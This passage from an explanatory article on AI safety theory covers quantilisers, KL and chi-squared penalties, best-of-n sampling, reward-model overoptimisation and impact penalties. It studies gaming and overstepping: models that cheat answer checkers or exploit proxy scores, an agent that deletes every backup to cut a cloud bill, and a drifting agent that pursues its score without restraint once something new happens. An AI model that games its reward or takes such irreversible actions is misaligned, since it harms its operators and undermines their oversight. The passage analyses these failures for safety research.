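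The researchers interpret the failures as a bias towards unbounded maximisation of a single objective. That describes what happened to the quantity, but it probably doesn't describe what the models were doing. The models were prompted to optimise for the best rewards, and the rewards got worse as the level moved away from its target, so a competent maximiser would have stopped eating. SatisfIA counts an agent as a maximiser only if it searches for the best action, so these runs are not evidence of maximising.

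One of the researchers' own hypotheses, that the model imitates its past actions, fits the logs better. A language model is trained to continue text, and after many steps its context consists largely of its own actions. After portions of 15, 20, 25 and 30, the obvious continuation is 35. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* gives this self-imitation as the leading explanation, but the researchers leave open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there is more than one objective.

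Another of their hypotheses is that the way models are trained may contribute to the failures. If developers add up several rewards in fixed proportions, a model can do as well by pursuing one as by balancing them all. For example, if a model divides ten units between two resources and earns one point per unit, a split of ten and zero earns the same as five and five. If the reward for each resource is instead the square root of its amount, the even split earns about 4.5 points and the uneven one about 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards like the square root, which flatten out as a quantity grows, or on rewards that fall once there is too much of it. They have not shown that this would prevent the failures.

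More recent work supports the idea that an agent's history matters. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a study from March 2026, gave language-model agents the goal of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents held to the goal well under pressure to abandon it, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and then failed to correct course. The goal was to maximise something, so the result doesn't establish that newer models can keep a quantity within limits. It does suggest that a model's resistance to pressure is a poor guide to what it will do after a run of bad decisions.

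Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. In the homeostasis tasks, the current levels contain all the information a model needs, so an experimenter can delete the history and show the model only the latest state. A model that was copying its own past actions should then recover. If it keeps raising a level that is already far too high, copying cannot be the whole explanation. The proposal also includes an automatic count of how often runs go wrong and when, which would supply the missing failure rates.

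## What does a quantiliser guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Weighting the acceptable cloud plans by how often engineers choose them turned the satisficer into a quantiliser. Taylor proved that every quantiliser has a limit on its expected hidden harm, even if nobody can tell which actions are harmful. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the dispute is about whether the proof's assumptions fit a real agent.

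### Where the limit comes from

Write P(a) for the probability that the base distribution gives to an action a, and Q(a) for the quantiliser's probability. An action wholly inside the top fraction q gets Q(a) = P(a)/q. The action at the cut-off gets at most that much, and everything below it gets nothing. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

The quantiliser therefore never makes an action more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. Now let h(a) be the action's hidden harm, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) gives Q(a)h(a) ≤ P(a)h(a)/q, and adding this up over all the actions gives

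expected hidden harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden harm of the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the people it learned from, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times, as MIRI explained when it announced the paper. The score only ranks the actions, so this limit holds however bad the score is. The proof requires the harm to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

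Ties do not affect the limit. When several actions tie at the cut-off score, Carey's definition lets the designer order them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

Amounts here are in thousands of dollars, so the base harm for the cloud bill is 0.099 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.99, or $1,990.

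| q | Chance of deleting all backups | Expected saving | Expected hidden harm | Limit on harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 20.04 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 18.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 40.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50.4 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 30.5 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 54 | 109 | 199 | −55 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,990 | −910 |

At q = 0.1 the harm is exactly at the limit, because both harmful plans lie wholly inside the top tenth and the agent makes each of them ten times as likely. The best setting is 0.3. With a larger q the agent sometimes picks plan B, which saves only 20, and with a smaller q it picks the harmless plan C less often. If q is below about 0.043, the company would do better to copy its engineers, and below about 0.024 it would do better to leave the bill alone. Taylor's theorem still holds at q = 0.001, but the limit it gives there is an expected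 loss of nearly two million dollars.

### Why no other rule offers more

Suppose the designer wants the same limit to hold for every possible pattern of hidden harm. All the harm could come from a single action, and the agent would then break the limit if it took that action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. This could be any action, so the agent has to respect the cap Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for all of them. Under those caps, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out. A quantiliser does this, so no other rule with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score.

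Taylor's forum post *Another view of quantilizers* restates the result as a choice made against an adversary. The designer knows only a limit on how much the proxy overestimates the true value on average over the base distribution, and the adversary makes the true values as bad as that limit allows. The best response is to use a quantiliser with some value of q, or to refuse the job if no quantiliser can guarantee a positive result. A company that knew only the savings, the base probabilities and the average hidden harm of 1.99 could calculate a guaranteed value for each q by subtracting 1.99/q from the expected saving. The guaranteed value is highest at q = 0.3, which also happens to be the best setting in the full table. The agent should refuse the job only if the average hidden harm might be 20.04 or more, because the engineers save 20.04 on average.

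A more obvious way to combine a score with human behaviour is to add a bonus to each action for how likely a human is to take it, then choose the action with the highest total. Carey points out that this can lose the guarantee entirely. The agent takes one action with certainty, which makes that action 1/P(a) times as likely as it was under human behaviour, where P(a) is its original probability. With only five plans, the damage is limited. But "drop one backup copy" might be 10,000 different schedules of commands, each with a base probability of about one in 100,000. An agent that picks one of them for certain could have an expected hidden harm of about $201 million, consistent with everything the company knows about its engineers. The corresponding limit for a quantiliser with q = 0.1 is still $19,900, because it spreads its choice over all the schedules. If actions vary continuously, as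 a steering angle does, each exact action has probability zero, and there is no limit on the expected harm from an agent that always picks one.

### When the score leaves out benefits as well

Taylor's theorem assumes that the missing part of the value is always a cost. Carey's version allows it to be positive or negative, requiring only that it average at least −k over the human demonstrations. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should get it right when demonstrating. Which rule has the best guarantee depends on how large the missing benefits and costs can be.

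If the missing part can never exceed some ceiling c, quantilising gives the best guarantee:

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 0 this is Taylor's result. The last term shows how much even small unscored benefits weaken the guarantee. If any plan might bring the company up to $5,000 of benefit that the savings leave out, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls by 45, from 30.5 to −14.5. It falls this far because hidden benefits on common plans can offset a much larger harm on a rare one, leaving the average unchanged. If everything else the engineers did was worth an extra $5,000, Plan E could cost nearly seven million dollars instead of one million without changing their average. The best setting of q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, much closer to plain imitation.

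Now suppose that the hidden harm a plan can do is limited but its hidden benefit is not. Either maximising or imitating then gives the best guarantee. If the limit on harm is 30, taking E guarantees 90 − 30 = 60, while copying the engineers guarantees only 18.05. If the limit is above about 72, imitation is better. Quantilising is never better than both, because the engineers' average is no longer much evidence about the plans it favours. For example, doing nothing might have a hidden benefit of about 63 while every other plan does the full 30 of harm. The engineers' average would still be −1.99, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 never chooses to do nothing, so it would get 50.4 − 30 = 20.4.

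If hidden costs have no floor or ceiling, only imitation has any guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often, so an adversary can put a huge cost on the first and a balancing benefit on the second. At q = 0.3 the agent never takes plan A and takes plan C two thirds of the time instead of a fifth. If A had a hidden benefit of $2 million and C a hidden cost of $3 million, the two would cancel on average for the engineers, but the quantiliser would have an expected hidden loss of $2 million. Multiplying both figures by a thousand would multiply that loss by a thousand and leave the engineers' average at zero.

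### Three games

Carey also tested quantilisation on three modified games in 2019. The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of recorded human play. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the recorded play and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True goal | What the maximiser did |
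|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | how far the robot leans forward | stay up and move forward | leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | points in the game | points without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximisers got high proxy scores but poor true scores in all three games, and the quantilisers got better true scores in each. Simply copying the players, without using the proxy, did somewhat better than quantilising in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Quantilising did clearly better only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01.

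These results do not follow the theory. Of the three, quantilising has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the missing part of the score has a ceiling because trapping the ball can only lose points. Yet a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy score there. Quantilising did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee, probably because the human players' runs with more forward lean also tended to be better, so selecting for lean selected better runs. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems don't cover: the agent sees only samples from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the quantiliser. Sampling error must have mattered in Video Pinball, because the top hundredth of 380 recordings is about four games.

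The networks in Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units, so the experiments are weak evidence about current agents. They show that moderate selection can avoid exploits that full maximisation finds, but imitation also avoided them and usually performed at least as well.

### Finding a base distribution to trust

The theorem compares the agent with its base distribution, so it is reassuring only if the base distribution is safe. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if the base distribution gives such plans very low probability. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

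A uniformly random base distribution would not work, because nearly all random sequences of commands achieve nothing. The agent would need a tiny q to do anything useful, which would make the limit on harm correspondingly high. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes using a model that imitates humans, or at least a distribution over policies whose outcomes people can evaluate.

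A very accurate imitator can leave a quantiliser with almost nothing to choose from. If it can predict that a particular engineer will remove the idle machines, it gives that plan nearly all the probability. The designer could instead ask what the engineer would do in slightly different circumstances, such as after seeing the options in another order. This should bring in some reasonable alternatives, because people often fail to take a plan because it did not occur to them, not because they rejected it. It could also bring in mistakes, because some changes in circumstances make people's decisions worse.

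An inaccurate imitator is more dangerous. Suppose it gives plan E a probability of one in a hundred instead of the true one in a thousand, and lowers plan D's probability by the same amount. Copying this imitator would still earn the company 9.5 on average, so nothing would look badly wrong. But a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would delete the backups one time in ten, and its net value would fall from 30.5 to −55. The theorem still holds, but its bound is relative to the imitator's behaviour rather than the engineers'.

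This matters for language models, which are the obvious candidates for imitating humans. A model trained on human writing can continue a text in the voice of someone reckless or dishonest, or produce something that no engineer would write. Such outputs may be rare, and developers have the least data about rare actions. If the outputs score well, a quantiliser makes them up to 1/q times as likely.

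### Setting q

*Embedded Agency* gives the formula q = c/r, where c is the proxy's average overestimate over the base distribution and r is the expected overestimate the designer will accept. If c is $1,990, a company prepared to risk $10,000 on the cloud bill would set q at about 0.2.

It is hard to know c. Half of the base harm in the example comes from one engineer in a thousand. If the company audited 300 past jobs, it would have about a 74% chance of missing that case and would probably estimate the average harm at near 1 instead of 2. It would then set q near 0.1 and run twice the risk it had agreed to. *Embedded Agency* also warns that optimising harder seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. If the company lowered q from 0.1 to 0.01, its expected savings would rise from 50.4 to 54, but the true result would fall from a gain of 30.5 to a loss of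 55.

Gillen tries to replace the designer's judgement with a measurement. The designer tests the proxy on cases held back from training and calculates an upper limit on its average error over ordinary policies. The agent then chooses the mix of policies whose worst-case value, given this limit, is highest, so it optimises harder when the proxy is more reliable. If the limit is on the average distance between proxy and true value, the chosen mix is always a quantiliser. Gillen prefers a limit based on how much probability the agent assigns to the true value. With that limit, the agent sometimes also cuts off the very top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy. This would help with the cloud bill, where an agent that discarded E and took D every time would have a net value of 40.

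Gillen's demonstration uses artificial data and an invented error limit, so it doesn't show how tight a real limit would be. A commenter on the post worried that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise slightly harder. Gillen replied that a value of q set by theory should be less tempting to change than one set by hand. That seems optimistic when a company can see the extra savings and has never experienced the rare disaster.

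An agent might also adjust its own setting as it learns. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues left this as an open question in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Later papers study how to tune similar settings for language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a system that keeps whichever of a model's several answers has the highest proxy score. The true reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew, and the researchers found the number at which it peaked. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes a related method on a small set of samples for which the developer can get a trusted rating. Such tuning can correct a common flaw in the score, but a few hundred trusted ratings would usually miss a plan like E, as the audit did.

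### Ordinary actions with enormous effects

Taylor recognised that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose an engineer's choice between two suppliers sometimes causes a $10 million disaster, through a long chain of events, and equally often prevents one. Over many engineers, the two effects cancel out, so imitating them causes no net loss on average. But the theorem limits only the harm and does not guarantee that the agent keeps the benefits. If every such choice either causes or prevents a disaster, the harm alone averages $5 million per choice, so at q = 0.1 the limit on expected hidden harm is $50 million.

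Carey found that only imitation has a guarantee in this case, and many real decisions might fall under it if their distant effects are large enough. In practice, though, the loss occurs only if ranking by score favours the disasters over the benefits. If distant effects are unrelated to savings on the cloud bill, they should cancel out for the quantiliser as they do for the engineers. Assuming they are unrelated is reasonable for accidents, but less so for effects that a capable agent can foresee and that raise its score, such as gaining control of the company's accounts. Relying on this assumption also gives up much of the theorem's appeal, which was that it required no assumption about how the score and the hidden harm are related.

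Taylor suggests specifying a restricted domain in which the agent has low impact, without requiring low impact everywhere. The guarantee is most believable for narrow jobs of this sort, where people can check most of the consequences and the score is unlikely to leave out large benefits. Cutting a cloud bill may be such a job, unlike running a company.

### A maximiser with a few bits to spend?

Another objection is that a quantiliser is just a maximiser with a limit on how many bits it can send. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, on average one plan in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so the first such plan probably appears near position 1/q. Writing down that position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and about 10 at q = 0.001. A maximiser that could send only this many bits, plus a fixed overhead, could therefore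 do about as well as the quantiliser.

Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random programs, a plan that takes n bits to write has a probability of roughly one in 2ⁿ. A quantiliser with q near that probability will find a plan at least as good as the best one a maximiser could write in n bits. Critics conclude that quantilising adds nothing to the older idea of restricting an AI's output, which MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

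The first half of this argument is correct, and Gillen uses the same quantity, −log q, to measure how hard an agent optimises. The second half depends on using random programs as the base distribution. If the plans come from engineers instead, the agent can use its bits only to choose among plans that engineers would draft. With ten bits it can pick one draft out of 1,024, but it can't write a plan of its own. Plan E has a 1% chance of appearing in ten random drafts, and the quantiliser with q = 0.1 also picks it 1% of the time. So the comparison describes the method fairly, and the method's safety still comes from the people who supplied the drafts.

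A quantiliser can also add only a little to human ability before its guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. As a very rough guide, Gillen suggests that an agent with q = 0.001 is about as capable as the best of a thousand people. To find a plan that an engineer would think of once in a billion attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion, or about 30 bits of optimisation. Its expected hidden harm could then be up to a billion times the engineers' own, which is nearly two trillion dollars in the cloud bill example.

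## Do the limits used in training language models work like quantilisation?

A quantiliser needs a base distribution and a score, and developers of language models have both. The reference model, a copy of the language model from before optimisation, can serve as the base distribution because it gives every possible answer a probability. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

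Developers commonly use three methods to limit how far optimising for the score moves a model away from the reference model. They can draw several answers and keep the best, subtract a penalty for diverging from the reference model, or stop training early. Only the first method has a quantiliser's guarantee.

### Keeping the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if the reference model produces it at least once. If it has probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is at most n × p. So best-of-n makes no answer more than n times likelier, and the quantiliser's limit on harm carries over with n in place of 1/q:

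expected hidden harm of best-of-n ≤ n × expected hidden harm of the reference model

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n picks a given answer when no two answers tie. That probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than the given one and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For plan D in the cloud bill example, F is 0.999 and G is 0.9, so best-of-10 over the engineers' plans picks D 64% of the time. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

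| n | Chance of deleting all backups | Expected saving | Expected hidden harm | Limit on harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 40.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 44.7 | 16.4 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 53.8 | 104 | 199 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 75.3 | 636 | 1,990 | −561 |

Best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.1, but it saves less (44.7 against 50.4) because ten draws sometimes contain nothing better than plan B. It is more convenient, because the developer needs only a supply of answers and a way to score them.

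The cap depends on how often a developer repeats the process. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on best-of-n answers, as Beirami and colleagues mention. If a developer then uses the fine-tuned model as the reference for another round, the caps multiply. Three rounds of best-of-10 can make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

### Penalising divergence

Developers usually measure how far a model has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. For each answer, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new model gives:

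KL divergence = Σ new probability × log(new probability ÷ reference probability)

Under best-of-n no ratio exceeds n, so the divergence cannot exceed log n nats, where log is the natural logarithm. Beirami and colleagues proved a tighter limit of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.40 nats for n = 10. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value, but it can be far too high. If the reference model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

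A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the expected score. The cloud bill agent with optimisation pressure λ had this kind of penalty, with β = 1/λ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy for a language model has the same form, with each answer's probability proportional to reference probability × e^(score/β).

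The penalty does not itself cap the ratio for any answer. The only limit comes from the range of the scores, and it rises exponentially as the penalty weakens. With β = 10, the penalised agent deletes all the backups 25% of the time, about 250 times as often as the engineers. Its KL divergence is only 1.88 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for the quantiliser with q = 0.1. Measured by KL divergence, the penalised agent therefore stays closer to the engineers' behaviour than the quantiliser does, even though it is more dangerous.

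This happens because KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios. Making an answer a million times more likely adds only about 14 to its logarithm, and the average weights that 14 by how often the model gives the answer. Some researchers therefore prefer the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios themselves and subtracts 1. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The next table shows the highest probability that an agent could give to a rare plan under each measure, with the limit set at this quantiliser's value.

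| Limit | Plan with base probability 1 in 1,000 | Plan with base probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No plan more than 10 times likelier | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of 2.30 nats | 43% | 20% |

These are worst cases, and ordinary training may stay far from them. But a designer who worries about rare disasters wants a limit that holds in the worst case. If a plan is a thousand times rarer to begin with, its maximum probability is a thousand times lower under the cap, but only about half as high under the KL limit.

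### What a chi-squared penalty adds

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that maximises its score minus a chi-squared penalty for departing from a reference model. The model never gives answers that score below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability rises linearly with its score. This resembles a quantiliser, except that a quantiliser raises the probability of every answer above its threshold by the same factor. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1, no answer can become more than about 10 times likelier than it was under the reference model. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit is about 22,000 times.

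A chi-squared penalty also has a guarantee of its own. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

with both improvements in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy is better than the old one. The designer needs to know r, though, and one rare plan can change it completely. For the cloud bill, the correlation between savings and net value is 0.30. An audit that happened to miss the engineer who deletes the backups would put it at 0.99.

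Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a small grid world, and also on a language model. Without a penalty, the trained policy scored far below the reference policy in all five. In insulin dosing, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the policy trained without a penalty scored −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the reference policy. Neither a KL penalty on each decision, which gave −73,400, nor a chi-squared penalty on each decision improved on the reference policy.

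The large gain came when the researchers penalised divergence in the situations that the policy reached as well as in its actions, which raised the score to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. Giving slightly too little insulin looks like a small change at each dose, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. For this task, the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less than whether the penalty covered the consequences of the policy's actions. The published comparison uses the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a real designer could not observe.

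### Does more optimisation eventually make answers worse?

The cloud bill's net value rises and then falls as n grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

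The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fitted the formula d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is highest at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak. The initial rise is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' theorem that a little optimisation can help.

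Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve but used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. The same KL divergence can therefore represent different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method.

Gao and colleagues also compared a KL penalty with early stopping, which ends training before the model has moved too far. The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence, so the penalty had in effect the same result as stopping sooner. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. Like the KL penalty, early stopping doesn't cap any answer's probability, and they point out that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

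Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. Using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, it finds that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods.

How far a developer should optimise depends on how much preference data the proxy has behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

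σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling, and the extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data raises the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drawing up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fitted barely better than log M itself (it explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0%), but the difference was clearer for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. This 500-fold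 increase in comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

The theory assumes that each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve, so it leaves out rare disasters. The experiments would probably miss them too, because they measure average quality over a modest number of questions, as judged by another model. An answer that does great harm once in a million times would hardly change that average.

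Huang and colleagues checked answers to school and university questions against the correct ones instead of using a gold model. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, taking the best of 8,192 answers made a small language model 5.6% less accurate on primary-school mathematics than giving one answer. With a better reward model of 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 13.1%. Their method, which approximates the chi-squared-penalised model, changed accuracy by +0.9% and +12.4% respectively, so it prevented the loss with the weak reward model and performed about as well as taking the best answer with the strong one. They tuned the strength of their penalty but not the number of answers, which favours their method.

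Huang and colleagues' explanation uses the same cap as the quantiliser's guarantee. When n answers are drawn, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was originally. The reward model's mean squared error can therefore grow by at most a factor of n, so its expected error is at most √(n × the original mean squared error). Drawing more answers improves the chance of finding a good one but raises this limit on the error. They also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

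One remedy is to pick less greedily among the n answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests a version that chooses at random but favours higher scores. Like any rule that picks one of n draws, it keeps the cap of n. In a test where the proxy ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse, this method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about, because a reward model may be accurate only for typical answers.

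*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also contains a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The paper states the theorem for every bounded true reward, but it can't hold that generally. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.07 at n = 30, 0.92 at n = 3,000 and almost zero at n = 1,000,000. A single peak follows if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. The paper's experiments fit that pattern, but a developer who has tested a proxy only up to n = 100 can't assume that the pattern continues at larger n.

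### When a small divergence gives no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so a score above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score but less than 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence. If those high scores are all errors, the true value barely changes.

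Hard optimisation can work well even with a weak KL penalty if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The researchers looked at two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model scored too highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. They add that the errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

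Capping the score stops its average from growing in this way, but hidden harm can still be heavy-tailed. The same theorem then applies to the harm, so a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can have enormous expected harm. Quantilisation and best-of-n sampling prevent this by limiting expected harm to a fixed multiple of the reference model's, provided the reference model's expected harm is finite.

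Another problem arises when the reference model only imitates the people whom designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the behaviour it has seen, and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis is that the person acts normally until some new kind of event happens, and from then on does whatever gets the highest score. No amount of data from before the event can count against this hypothesis. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits, the imitator must give it at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the hypothesis that the person always acts normally.

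That weight is tiny, but an agent can adopt the behaviour completely with a KL divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats, over its whole lifetime. Spread over a million words, this is less than 0.0001 nats per word. So a KL limit that looks strict at each step can allow the agent to pursue its proxy score without restraint once something new happens. More training data helps very little, because the simplest events that have not yet happened become only slightly more complicated.

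Cohen and colleagues describe quantilisation as closely related to KL penalties, but quantilisation also caps how much the probability of any behaviour can increase, which would help here. If the imitator assigned all such behaviour a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a quantiliser choosing among whole policies with q = 0.1 could raise that at most tenfold. The protection would be much weaker if the imitator assigned the behaviour a higher probability, as a real language model might.

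The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. As a partial test, the researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an openly available model. Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this, with results the researchers call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they do not yet have a practical version to test.

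### Do developers still use these penalties?

Some leading language models may now be trained without a KL penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all of them were trained with one. Developers now train models to reason by having a program check their final answers, for example against a known solution to a mathematics problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for this. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, and the standard version of the algorithm includes a KL penalty. But since 2025, some researchers have argued for dropping the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

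*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a GRPO formula with a second limit, called clipping, alongside the KL term. Clipping removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. It measures that change against a recent version of the model, not the reference model. If a developer keeps clipping but drops the KL penalty, many small updates can therefore still take the model a long way from the reference model.

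A very weak KL penalty works like quantilisation when answers simply pass or fail. Every passing answer has the same score, so the KL-penalised optimum multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches the reference model restricted to passing answers, which is a quantiliser with q equal to the reference model's pass rate. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers pass, and 0.1% of all its answers pass by cheating. In this limit, each passing answer becomes five times as likely, so the model cheats 0.5% of the time.

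Without the penalty, a model that always cheats and a model that never cheats can both get a perfect score. Which one training produces depends on where the model starts and how it learns. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that a KL penalty selects one solution where reward alone allows many. The penalty gives the least protection on hard tasks. If the reference model passes once in a million attempts and half of those passes are cheats, the optimal model under the penalty cheats half the time.

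Experiments with learned reward models provide some direct evidence about removing the KL penalty. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference model had a true score of 16.4. Training with the penalty raised the score to 16.8, while training without it lowered the score to 9.2. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. A program that checks answers makes different mistakes from a learned reward model, so neither result shows how much more a reasoning model would cheat without the penalty.

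## How can an agent be charged for its side effects?

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward based on what the agent changes in the world, unlike a KL penalty, which is based on how far a language model's behaviour differs from its reference model's.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the approach its general form. The agent maximises

score − weight × measure of change

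To measure side effects, they proposed comparing the world with the agent in it to one where it was never switched on. The comparison would cover millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these. They also wanted the agent's score to have a maximum that it could easily get close to. Otherwise, the agent might accept an enormous penalty for an even bigger score.

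### Choosing the weight

For the cloud bill, the measure of change is the number of irreversible units, and the weight determines which plan scores highest. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | E | Plan chosen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 19.95 | 34.9 | 49.5 | 65 | E: delete all backups | −910 |
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 33 | 40 | −410 | D: drop one copy | 40 |
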